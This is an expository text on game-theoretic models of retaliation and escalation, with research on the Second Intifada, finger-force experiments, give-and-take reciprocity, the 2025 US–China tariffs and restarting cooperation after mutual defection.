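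Many combinations of donation and response strength are stable against a rare newcomer. With these costs and benefits, players with a response strength of 0.5 can settle on donations of 0.5 each. One who gives slightly more gets half the increase back, and the gain just covers her extra cost. Likewise, any response strength between 0 and 1 supports a donation of the same size. At 0.5, each player earns 0.75 a round. At 1, each gives a full unit and earns 1, the most that two equal donors can earn.

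André and Day argue that in a population with a response strength of 0.5, a few newcomers who give slightly more can spread. The newcomers roughly break even against the others but do distinctly better against each other, because both give more and both gain from it. If their extra donation is small enough, this advantage outweighs their tiny loss against the others, even when newcomers are rare. The argument fails only at a response strength of exactly 1, where donations are already at their best level and newcomers cannot gain by meeting each other. André and Day's analysis of finite populations gave the same value.

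André and Day's simulations also ended at 1, but they introduced exact matching by hand in 1% of turns. Wahl and Nowak had not done this, and their simulations showed only a slight tendency towards strong responses. André and Day reply that a rule as simple as "give what you got" is more likely to arise in nature than by random drift through all possible straight lines. That is plausible, but their simulations show that exact matching persists once it exists, and are weaker evidence of how often it appears.

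The result is awkward for anyone who hopes that evolution prevents spirals, since 1 is precisely the response strength at which a disturbance never fades. The model leaves out disturbances, however, because its players settle without mistakes. When André and Day considered errors, they turned to a gentler family of rules in which a player moves only part of the way towards the other:

new donation = own last donation + γ × (other's last donation − own last donation).

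With γ = 1, a player exactly matches her partner's last donation, and with γ = 0.1, she closes a tenth of the gap each round. If her partner permanently gives less, the slower player eventually gives the same reduced amount, so her long-run response strength is 1 and the deterrent remains. But she hardly reacts to a one-off change. André and Day argue that errors therefore favour slow adjustment, because a player's own last donation reliably summarises how the relationship has gone.

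Adjusting slowly reduces the effect of a mistake, as the school run shows. Ruth drives ten days, but Omar miscounts them as eight. If he matches exactly, he drives eight, and the two then alternate between eight and ten, averaging nine. If he adjusts with γ = 0.1, he drives 9.8, and they settle at 9.9 each. The gain is smaller if Ruth really does drive only eight days and treats that as her new starting point. The two then meet at nine, whatever the value of γ, because one adds as many days as the other drops. Slow adjustment also never brings them back to ten, so each misreading has a small permanent effect, and several in the same direction add up.

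### Measuring the loop in a conflict

Researchers can know the response strengths in advance in a laboratory experiment or computer simulation, but in a real conflict they have to estimate them. The most carefully argued attempt concerns the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. By January 2005, more than 3,200 Palestinians and nearly 1,000 Israelis had died. Politicians and diplomats commonly called it a cycle of violence, which implies that both sides were retaliating.

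Jaeger and Paserman tested that assumption with the records of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation that lists the date and circumstances of every death on both sides. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each day's deaths on one side from both sides' deaths on the preceding days. If earlier Israeli deaths help to predict Palestinian deaths beyond what earlier Palestinian deaths predict, economists say that Israeli deaths "Granger-cause" Palestinian deaths, which suggests that Israel was responding. If earlier Palestinian deaths help to predict Israeli deaths in the same way, that suggests Palestinians were responding.

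The 2005 draft of Jaeger and Paserman's *The Cycle of Violence?* (2008) found that the chance of Palestinian deaths was 7.2 percentage points higher on the day after an Israeli death and 8.5 points higher on the fourth day. It found no comparable pattern in the other direction in daily, weekly or monthly figures. The published version reached the same conclusion: Israel responded predictably to Palestinian violence, but Palestinians did not respond predictably to Israeli violence. A loop requires each side to respond to the other, so on this reading there was none.

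Johannes Haushofer, Anat Biletzki and Nancy Kanwisher argued in 2010 that deaths were too narrow a measure, and also counted the Qassam rockets that militants fired from Gaza as part of the Palestinian response. They allowed different delays, up to 5 days for Palestinian deaths, 4 for Israeli deaths and 22 for rockets. With these changes they found that both sides retaliated. David Golan and Jonathan Rosenblatt objected in 2011 that the errors were too far from the bell-shaped distribution that the tests assume, and questioned whether the pattern of violence was stable enough over the period for the analysis. In *Reply to Golan et al*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher answered that they had already allowed for each year's separate level of violence, and maintained that both sides retaliated. They had used calendar years rather than political events because choosing the events would have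 been arbitrary.

In *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2017, Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock used only deaths from the original period and still found a Palestinian response. They attributed the earlier negative finding to the number of past days in the equations. If there were no response, a Palestinian pattern as strong as the one in the data would arise by chance 23% of the time with 14 days and 7.2% with eight, the number that standard criteria favoured. When they dropped individual days that added little, the probability fell to about 2%.

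The last of these figures should be discounted somewhat, because testing only the days that survive such a selection tends to make the result look stronger than it should. Asali and colleagues also showed that the original test produced too many false positives, with a rate of 10.6% for the Palestinian side instead of the intended 5%. That flaw cannot explain why Jaeger and Paserman found no response on that side.

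Their better argument is that ordinary regression handles these data badly, because no Israelis died on 81% of the days and no Palestinians died on 39%. In models built for data with many zeros, the evidence for a Palestinian response was stronger in some versions (a 1.1% chance of arising if there were no response) than in others (8.1%).

The two sides of this research dispute are closer than their conclusions suggest. Jaeger and Paserman published estimates that each Israeli death eventually led to 2.19 further Palestinian deaths (standard error 1.15) and each Palestinian death to 0.25 further Israeli deaths (standard error 0.15). Neither estimate is twice its standard error. The estimated Palestinian response was much smaller, but relative to their size the two estimates were about equally imprecise. Failure to find a statistically significant response is weak evidence that there was none.

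Asali and colleagues calculate a "kill ratio", the number of deaths one side eventually inflicts for each death it suffers if the other side does not retaliate. It was about 1.28 for Israel and 0.086 for the Palestinians. By the product rule, one Israeli death led to 1.28 Palestinian deaths, which led to 1.28 × 0.086, or 0.11, further Israeli deaths. Even by these estimates, from researchers who believe in the cycle, each full exchange was about a ninth as deadly as the one before, so retaliation alone would have died out quickly.

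Yet the violence lasted more than four years, so something besides retaliation kept it going. Jaeger and Paserman allow that some of it, particularly on the Palestinian side, served purposes outside their model. In the straight-line rule, this means d was not zero. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, account for this in their test for escalation, which checks whether the counter-reply to an attack is smaller than the original attack. Suppose each side answers damage of y with 1 + 0.5y. The product of the response strengths is only 0.25, but an attack of 1 brings a reply of 1.5 and a counter-reply of 1.75, while an attack of 6 brings 4 and then 3. Both sequences approach 2. A small incident can therefore grow even when both sides respond weakly, because each adds violence that it would have committed anyway.

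An average response can also hide opposite reactions. Jaeger and Paserman's equations combine revenge, which raises the other side's later violence, with deterrence and the loss of people who would have carried out attacks, both of which lower it. In their draft, failed Israeli assassination attempts were followed by a higher chance of Israeli deaths in the next week, which is consistent with revenge. Successful ones were followed by fewer Israeli deaths. Averaging the two could give a result near zero even though Palestinians were reacting to both. Death counts also leave out attacks that Israeli forces prevented, so Palestinian efforts to retaliate may have risen without an increase in deaths.

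The interval between measurements also matters. Klinenberg and colleagues examined United Nations records of attacks across the Israel–Gaza border from 2007 to 2017, logged in five-minute intervals. Israel took longer than a day to respond only 8% of the time, and the Gazan side 5%, so a daily total often includes an attack, the reply, and the reply to that. When the researchers grouped the records by day and applied the usual method, Israel appeared to respond to a single attack for about 30 days, although 99% of the episodes of violence ended sooner.

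They show mathematically that grouping replies by day can make a response look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its sign. In their data, the distortion seemed to come mainly from operations that lasted several days, rather than from when either side chose to strike. Their records begin two years after the period Jaeger and Paserman studied, when rockets and air strikes had largely replaced suicide bombings and ground incursions, so the size of the distortion in the earlier estimates remains unknown.

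## Proportional retaliation and misjudged injuries

People who want to avoid a spiral often resolve to repay an injury with one of the same size. By the product rule, two players who match each other exactly pass an injury back and forth without enlarging it. The conflict can still grow if an equal reply is too mild to deter small offences, or if people misjudge what an equal reply is.

### Small threats

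In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed how hard it is to commit to a large retaliation for a small provocation. Suppose Omar tells Ruth that if she is ever ten minutes late, he will never drive her children again. She has little reason to believe him, because he would also lose her help with his own children. If he instead threatens to be ten minutes late the next time, he can easily do it, and afterwards she knows what to expect. Schelling argued that splitting a large threat into a series of small ones lets a player prove, by answering the first few offences, that he will answer the rest. He also suggested that intermediate actions might help two players de-escalate a conflict.

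Small threats can be credible and still fail, as Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) show in *Escalating games*, because they may hurt too little. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 0, P = −3 and S = −5, to which they add a middle action. In the school run, the middle action could be turning up late. These are Ruth's payoffs:

| | Omar on time | Omar late | Omar absent |
|---|---|---|---|
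| **Ruth on time** | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| **Ruth late** | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| **Ruth absent** | 2 | 1 | −3 |

If Ruth can only drive on time or stay away, permanent retaliation deters her from staying away when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/5. At δ = 0.45, all later rounds together count for 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, of a present round. Staying away would gain her 2 now but lose her 3 in every later round, a loss worth 2.45 now. She would end up 0.45 worse off, so she drives on time.

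If the neighbours can also come late, and Omar answers lateness only with lateness, Ruth gains 1 the first time she is late and then loses 1 a round, because both are late from then on. With δ = 0.45, the later losses are worth 0.82 in total, so she ends up 0.18 ahead. Once both are always late, staying away lifts her from −1 to 1 for one round and then leaves both at −3. She gains 2 and then loses 2 a round, worth 1.64 in total, so she ends up 0.36 ahead. Ruth gains from both steps whenever δ is below 1/2. For any δ between 2/5 and 1/2, the neighbours can therefore sustain cooperation with two choices, but with three choices and replies in kind, full conflict is the only equilibrium outcome.

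The next table compares Ruth's plans at δ = 0.45, assuming Omar always copies the worse of their two moves from the last round.

| Ruth's plan | Her payoffs by round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 0, 0, 0, 0 … | 0 |
| Stay away at once | 2, −3, −3, −3 … | −0.45 |
| Come late from now on | 1, −1, −1, −1 … | 0.18 |
| Come late once, then stay away | 1, 1, −3, −3 … | 0.35 |

Defecting in two steps delays the full punishment by a round, which is enough to make it worthwhile. Omar loses 4.90 under the last plan. He could do the same to her, so each has a reason to defect first.

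Being late gives Ruth half the temptation of staying away but only a third of the punishment. If Omar stopped driving for good after her first late arrival, being late would lose her 1.45 overall, so she would be punctual. Dubovik and Parakhonyak argue that many players cannot retaliate so severely. An American president who wanted to answer a single cyberattack with a large military operation would need authorisation from Congress, which might consider the response excessive. International law also requires a state's response to be proportional to the injury, and governments usually follow the same principle when they expel each other's diplomats.

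### Many small steps

The same thing can happen in any prisoner's dilemma, however patient the players are. Dubovik and Parakhonyak number the actions from 1, full cooperation, to N, full defection. Each step up raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's, and any two levels taken by themselves form a prisoner's dilemma. After the first round, each player chooses the higher of the two levels that they played in the round before. The pair can stay at a level only if one step up does not pay:

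gain from one step ≤ loss per later round × δ/(1 − δ).

Their proposition is that for any δ below 1, there is a game with enough levels in which no pair of identical strategies of this kind is an equilibrium. The only steady outcome left in which both players act alike is full conflict. In the payoffs they construct, the gain from a step shrinks more slowly than the loss as the steps get finer. With the same T, R, P and S as above, a step a tenth of the way towards full defection earns 0.43, or 22% of the full temptation. When the other player matches it, it costs 0.3 a round, which is only 10% of the full punishment. For these payoffs, cooperation fails once

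N > (δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P)/(T − R))³ + 1.

| δ | Levels at which cooperation fails |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 2,462 |

Patient players can therefore sustain cooperation in this construction unless the steps are extremely fine. Other payoffs could break cooperation with fewer levels, and many would never break it. If the payoffs change evenly from one level to the next, the threshold stays at 2/5 however many levels there are. A large drop in payoffs at some level also stops escalation there if the players are patient enough. Dubovik and Parakhonyak leave open whether real conflicts have payoffs that break cooperation. They also show that cooperation can still break down when replies may be a fixed number of steps harsher than the offence, though this may take more levels.

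Dubovik and Parakhonyak's rule never lets a player de-escalate, so every step is permanent, including an accidental one. If Ruth is late once because of traffic, both neighbours are late from then on. Dubovik and Parakhonyak note that allowing milder replies would not have saved cooperation with their payoffs, so the ban on de-escalation is not why deterrence fails.

Proportional retaliation can escalate even when misreadings are unbiased, if neither player ever drops below her own last level. Suppose each player sometimes reads the other's level one step too high and equally often one step too low. A reading that is too low changes nothing, because the player stays at her own last level, but a reading that is too high moves both players up. If each player makes each kind of mistake in 5% of rounds, the pair climbs one level about every ten rounds, though neither wants to escalate.

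James Friedman and Larry Samuelson reached the opposite conclusion in 1990. They studied games with a continuous range of actions and required small deviations to bring only small punishments. Patient enough players could still sustain cooperation and return to it after a deviation. The results differ because Friedman and Samuelson scale the punishment to what the offender gained, while Dubovik and Parakhonyak scale it to how far the offender deviated.

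A permanent punishment deters an offence only if it lowers the offender's payoff in each round by at least (1 − δ)/δ times the gain from the offence, or 1.22 times at δ = 0.45. Ruth gains 1 by coming late, and Omar's lateness lowers her payoff by only 1 a round. A slightly harsher reply would deter her. But Omar can see how late she was and has to guess what she gained from it, so it is much easier for him to match her lateness.

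Two experiments in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* varied what players had to pay to increase their capacity to harm a partner. Aggression deterred partners when adding capacity was expensive and failed to deter them when it was cheap, but the paper's predictions did not hold at medium cost. This complicates Schelling's advice, since a step small enough for one player to threaten credibly may also be easy for the other to answer.

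### Pushing back with equal force

Proportional retaliation assumes that players can match an injury. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, tested this with six pairs of people who pressed on each other's fingers. Each person rested the left index finger under a lever fitted with a force sensor. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

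The force rose in every pair, by 38% a turn on average. At that rate, eight turns look like this:

| Turn | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (newtons) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 2.38 | 3.29 |

The final push is 13 times as strong as the first. Shergill and colleagues measured an average rise of 3.2 newtons over the eight turns, close to the 3.04 newtons in this calculation. To hold the force steady, each person would have had to aim for about 72% of the force they had just felt.

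Shergill and colleagues proposed that the brain predicts the sensation a person's own movement will cause and weakens it. A push would then feel lighter to the person giving it than an equal push they receive, so each partner would press harder to match what they felt. To test this, they had 12 more people feel a push on one finger and then reproduce it on the same finger. People consistently pushed too hard when they pressed with their other hand. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a motor that pressed the finger, a link the brain had not learned to predict.

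Later experiments support this explanation for people who press on their own finger. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) estimated from one data set of about 120 people that a self-made force felt 38% weaker than the same force made through a slider. This figure matches the 38% rise per turn only by coincidence. A force that feels 38% weaker has to be 61% larger to feel equal, so this effect alone would predict faster escalation than the pairs showed.

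It is less clear whether this explains the escalation between two people. Someone pressing on a partner's finger cannot feel that finger and has to judge the force from their own fingertip. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, repeated the exchange under these conditions with a wider range of starting forces, from 2 to 10 newtons. People tested alone pressed too hard when the force was below about 2 newtons and too softly when it was above. Sixteen pairs then sat side by side with a curtain between them and, as this would predict, large forces fell until they settled. One typical pair settled between 2 and 3 newtons.

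Shergill's pairs started far below that range and ended near it. Their pushes may have been climbing towards a stable level, but eight turns from a very light push could not have shown whether they would stop rising. In the straight-line rule, pushes that start light climb to a stable level when the response strength is below 1 and d, the unprovoked part of each reply, is positive. The curtain pairs are better evidence of how the exchange ends because they started from both light and heavy pushes.

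Takagi and colleagues also tested 15 pairs face to face. Most of the pairs pressed much too softly, so the force quickly died away. In each pair, either both partners did this or neither did. These pairs should have misjudged force as much as the separated pairs did, but something about facing a stranger outweighed that effect. The researchers could not tell from the experiment what it was.

### Giving and taking

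People may also misjudge an injury because of how they interpret it. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2008) reported five experiments on this in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*. They used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. In one version, a partner with $100 gave the participant $50. In the other, the participant had $100 and the partner took $50. Both versions left each player with $50. The players then swapped roles, which gave the participant the same power over the partner.

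*The more you take the more you lose* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports that in the version with 40 students, participants who had received $50 gave back $49.50 on average. Those who had lost $50 left their partners with only $42, so they took $58. (The article gives this as $48, which does not fit the $42.) The students did not keep the money, but the result was the same when people in downtown Chicago played for $10 and kept it.

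If every reply exceeded the last one by the same 16%, the amounts taken would run $50, $58, $67, $78 and $91, and the sixth player would take everything. The researchers did see takers take more over repeated exchanges, while gifts stayed level. In another experiment, they found that people's reactions to gaining or losing money did not explain the difference.

The players saw the same split differently. Keysar told Krakovsky, in *How Conflicts Escalate*, that people see someone who gives them $50 as more generous than someone who takes only $30 from them, although the taker leaves them with $70. Takers also do not realise how greedy they look. Ruth could take a little, think it fair, and be surprised by the size of Omar's reply. She would then see it as an unprovoked injury and retaliate. Keysar concluded that returning what was taken is not enough to undo the damage.

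Children show a similar pattern. Vogelsang and Tomasello (2016), in *Giving Is Nicer than Taking*, had 144 three- and five-year-olds share gummy bears with a puppet that either gave them or took from them three, five or seven out of ten. The children were less generous after the puppet had taken than after it had given, when both left them with the same number. Those in the taking games also took more as the rounds went on. But the number of gummy bears the puppet left them explained about 32% of the variation in their responses, and whether it had given or taken explained about 5%. In a smaller follow-up in which the children won or lost gummy bears in a lottery, they responded the same way to winning and losing.

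Among adults, the pattern depends on where the experiment takes place. Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, found that Singaporeans escalated when players took from each other but repaid gifts in kind. Americans repaid taking in kind and became more generous in response to gifts, which contradicts Keysar's results from Chicago. People in Hong Kong behaved like the Singaporeans. The researchers attributed the difference to whether people focus on making gains or avoiding losses, and reproduced it within one culture by changing that focus.

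Other studies found no escalation. In the two studies reported in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, participants consistently repaid kindness but did not consistently repay unkindness. In *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, people who had lost money to one player took about the same amount from a third person. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, McCurry, May and Donaldson (2024) had 104 people in romantic relationships play a reaction game against their partners. The winner of each round chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear. Partners retaliated, but the blasts did not grow louder over the 30 rounds, and the result was the same in a further sample of 58 people.

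Some of the Chicago group later concluded that escalation is fragile. UChicago News' *Why fight?* describes seven experiments by James VanderMeer and colleagues (2019), in which more than 1,000 people in public places in Chicago could give money to someone or take it. People escalated less when the researchers encouraged them to think first, even with very simple questions. Nicholas Epley, who worked on both the 2008 and the 2019 studies, said he was most interested in how hard it is to get people to escalate. In an abandoned experiment, the researchers asked participants to insult each other, and nearly all refused. McCurry and colleagues likewise found that partners were less aggressive when they paused for 5 to 15 seconds before choosing the noise level.

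The tendency to repay taking with more taking is therefore real, but it is easy to interrupt and varies between populations. It is most dangerous when people respond quickly and cannot easily find out how the other side saw the original act.

### The US–China tariffs of 2025

Governments that exchange tariffs can at least see each other's exact rates. On 2 April 2025 the United States announced an additional 34% tariff on Chinese goods, and two days later China announced 34% on American goods. The United States raised its rate to 84% and then to 125%, and China matched each increase within two days, so both rates stood at 125% by 11 April. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments agreed to return to the original 34%, keeping 10 points in force and suspending the other 24.

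They have since renewed the truce several times. On 9 November 2026, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026) reported that China's Customs Tariff Commission would suspend the 24 points for two more months and keep the 10% in place. That extends the truce to 10 January 2027.

The tariff climb in April 2025 fits the models in this section quite well. China matched every American rise, but this did not deter the next one. China's response strength was 1 and the American one was above 1, so their product was above 1 and the tariffs grew. The climb probably stopped at 125% because a tariff that high makes most goods too expensive to sell, so a further rise would have done little more harm. The threat of retaliation remains. Xinhua reported that the commission was watching an American plan to replace tariffs that are no longer valid with new ones, and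 would adjust its countermeasures accordingly.

The models explain the truces less well. Under Dubovik and Parakhonyak's rule, neither side ever lowers its tariffs, yet a month after the peak both governments cut their rates by 115 points. Misjudgement also explains little, because the rates were public, although each government could still have misjudged how much harm its own tariff did.

Bargaining explains the reversal better. A government that raises a tariff in order to trade it away wants the other side to offer something for its removal. By suspending the 24 points instead of abolishing them, both governments kept something to restore or trade away. When the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the latest extension on 23 September 2026, he said he wanted to see whether the two countries could reach "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan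 10* (2026). He added that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products. By November the two countries were preparing matching cuts in farm tariffs, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026).

China's complaints also suggest that Washington used new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who urged it to stop doing so. The tariff increases of April 2025 are harder to classify, because a government would have raised its rate after the other's reply whether it wanted leverage or retaliation.

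## Why mutual defection lasts

At the end of a spiral, Ruth and Omar each make every trip themselves and earn 1 point a round instead of 3. Both would rather share the driving again, but neither can restart it alone. Whether Ruth should try sharing again depends on what she expects Omar to do afterwards.

### Mutual defection as an equilibrium

Always defecting is an equilibrium at every δ because a player who drives while the other always stays at home only loses. It is also subgame perfect, because the same is true after every history. The lecture handout *notes for repeated games* gives the general result that if players repeat an equilibrium of the single round regardless of what has happened before, they are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game.

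Patience doesn't end mutual defection. At δ = 0.99, the neighbours expect a hundred more rounds and each loses about 200 points by not cooperating, yet neither gains by being the first to cooperate. No equilibrium gives either of them less, since each can always secure 1 point a round by staying at home.

Many better equilibria exist too. According to the folk theorem, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player more than he could secure alone, can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. These equilibria need not be fair. Ruth could skip every fourth week while Omar always drives, which gives her 3.5 points a round on average and him 2.25. Omar will put up with this if he expects that staying at home even once would end the sharing for good. At δ = 0.9, even in a week when Ruth skips, he expects about 21 points from carrying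 on and 10 from staying at home.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended the folk theorem from payoffs to behaviour. He showed that almost any behaviour observed over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with perfect equilibrium. A twenty-week quarrel can be part of an equilibrium whether or not it ends in reconciliation.

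The theory therefore allows both lasting cooperation and lasting defection, and doesn't predict which will occur. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". A common solution is to assume that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for them all, but that assumption is hard to defend for two people who have just been through a defection spiral.

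### Would a tit-for-tat player carry out the threat?

If Omar plays tit for tat, Ruth can end the quarrel by driving. But a sensible player might not stick to tit for tat once a quarrel has begun. In the earlier example, with δ = 0.9, Omar would do better to overlook Ruth's defection than to retaliate. Subgame perfection requires the rule to be worth following in every situation, and tit for tat has four, depending on who defected in the last round. The table compares what Ruth gets by following the rule with what she gets by breaking it once and then going back to it, while Omar follows it throughout.

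| Last round | Her move under tit for tat | Payoffs if she follows it | Payoffs if she breaks it once | Following it is at least as good when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Only Omar defected | Defect | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Only Ruth defected | Cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5 … | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 0, 5, 0, 5 … | δ ≤ 1/4 |

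The top two rows contain the same pair of payoff streams in opposite columns, so the patience that deters a first defection also makes forgiving better than retaliating. Only at a discount factor of exactly 2/3 is it optimal both to refrain from defecting first and to retaliate against a defection.

Likewise, the conditions in the bottom two rows both hold only if δ is exactly 1/4. Since δ cannot equal both 2/3 and 1/4, tit for tat is never subgame perfect with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At δ = 2/3, for example, a player in mutual defection expects 3 points from continuing to defect and 6 from cooperating once.

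Some payoffs do bring the two values together. In the game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player costs c now and brings in b next round, which is worth δb today. If δb is greater than c, cooperating is always worthwhile, even when the rule calls for retaliation. If δb is less than c, it never is. Retaliation and cooperation are both acceptable only when

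δ = c/b.

If cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, tit for tat is subgame perfect only when the discount factor δ is exactly 1/3. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* calls this an unrealistic "knife-edge condition".

Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly which payoffs make tit for tat a best reply to itself after any history, and found that any sequence of moves is then a best reply to it. They also showed that the problem extends well beyond tit for tat. Suppose Ruth drove last week and Omar plays tit for tat. He will drive next week whether or not he drove last week, so Ruth faces the same future either way. Yet her own rule has her drive in one case and stay at home in the other. Both moves can be best replies only if they give her exactly the same payoff.

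Their theorem covers any pair of deterministic strategies in which at least one player, here Omar, looks only at the other's past moves. If such a pair is subgame perfect over a range of δ, both players must always defect. Because Omar ignores his own past moves, Ruth's future is equally good whatever he has played. Two futures that are equally good for her at every δ in a range must be identical round by round. Omar's past moves therefore don't affect what happens next, so he has no reason to cooperate.

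A threat that a player would always want to carry out must therefore depend on the player's own past moves as well as the opponent's. The repaired version of grim trigger does this, as do some of the strategies that restore cooperation. The result matters less for people who retaliate out of anger, since they may carry out a threat even when doing so lowers their payoff. Two tit-for-tat players are also still in Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 2/3, so the threat of retaliation deters defection as long as each player believes it.

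The last row of the table matters for lock-in because, at any δ above 1/4, a player who knew the other was playing tit for tat would want to leave mutual defection. At δ = 0.9, Ruth expects 10 points from staying at home for good and 27 from driving from now on, even though Omar will stay at home the first time she drives. Lock-in between two tit-for-tat players lasts only if they follow the rule without thinking, or if neither knows the other is following it.

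### The restart problem

To see how much such doubt matters, take the choice at the start of a relationship. Ruth can play grim trigger or always defect, and she thinks Omar has chosen grim trigger with probability x. If he always defects, starting with cooperation loses her 1 point, in the first round. If he plays grim trigger, it gains her 3/(1 − δ) points instead of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), a difference of (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worthwhile when x is at least

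(1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Lost if Omar always defects | Gained if Omar plays grim trigger | Belief needed (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |

The row for δ = 0.6 is the even-odds case mentioned earlier. At δ = 0.75, a one-in-five chance is enough. These figures are the same for tit for tat as for grim trigger, because both strategies earn the same against a player who always defects, and that player earns the same against either.

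The threshold also depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which does not appear in the grim-trigger condition. If S were −15 instead of 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/2. But at δ = 0.75 Ruth would risk 16 points to gain 4, so she would have to be 80% sure that Omar would cooperate. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo tested a game with payoffs in these proportions on 20 people, and cooperation was very low.

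Restarting cooperation after a spiral is harder than starting it. First, a grim-trigger partner cooperates at the outset but never returns to it after a defection, so Ruth now needs Omar to be someone who answers cooperation with cooperation. Second, when both choose at the same time, she has to cooperate twice before she can see whether he responds. At δ = 0.75, she risks 1.75 points to gain 5, so she has to think there is at least a 26% chance that he will respond. At δ = 0.9, the minimum is 10%.

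Those figures are modest, but mutual defection gives Ruth no evidence that would help her reach them. Omar's record before the flat tyre may show that he is no exploiter, but while both stay at home she can't tell whether he is unforgiving or just waiting for her. If she wasn't confident enough to try in the first week of the quarrel, more separate trips give her no new reason to try in the tenth, and Omar is in the same position.

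### How well beliefs predict cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how well the belief threshold explains people's choices. They had 266 undergraduates at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. Defecting on a cooperator earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating with a defector 12. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round to create six versions of the game. The table ranks these by the belief needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

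| δ | Reward (R) | Belief needed | Players who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | No belief is enough | 10% |

Cooperation falls as the required belief rises, except that the order is reversed for two versions in which few people cooperated. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six versions but became common in only two.

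The ranking emerged with practice. In people's first game, cooperation rates were similar in most versions, between 34% and 57%, but they diverged in later games. Where the required belief was below one half, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in games that began within the first ten rounds of the session to 71% in games that began between rounds 111 and 120. Over the same period, it fell from 31% to 22% where cooperation was an equilibrium but needed a stronger belief, and from 29% to 6% where cooperation was not an equilibrium.

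People seemed to be learning what to expect of others. In every version, people were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though their next partner was usually someone else. The increase ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points. People also tended to cooperate more after long games. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore end up with very different rates of cooperation if their early experiences differ, as some sessions did. In three of the nine sessions where the required belief was below one half, fewer people cooperated in the last game than in the first.

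The pooled experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey show the same pattern. In people's seventh game, first-round cooperation was 56% where the required belief was one half or less and 16% in other games. Among games in the first group, cooperation was roughly nine points higher for each ten-point fall in the required belief. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but needed a belief above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the required belief also helps explain initial cooperation in games with a known last round, where theory predicts none.

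The belief threshold is a better guide than the equilibrium condition because it accounts for what people risk by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether it is also better than measuring how far δ lies above the level at which the required belief is one half, because the two measures were too closely correlated across the experiments (−0.92). Both describe first moves with a new partner. Someone deciding whether to restart a broken relationship also has a history with the other player, and these experiments provide little evidence of how much that history changes the decision.

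In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed doubt about the partner by having participants play 24 games against a computer that they knew played grim trigger. Cooperation was the best choice whenever δ was above 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, a much steeper rise than when people play each other. Uncertainty about the partner seems to be a large part of why people fail to cooperate when they could.

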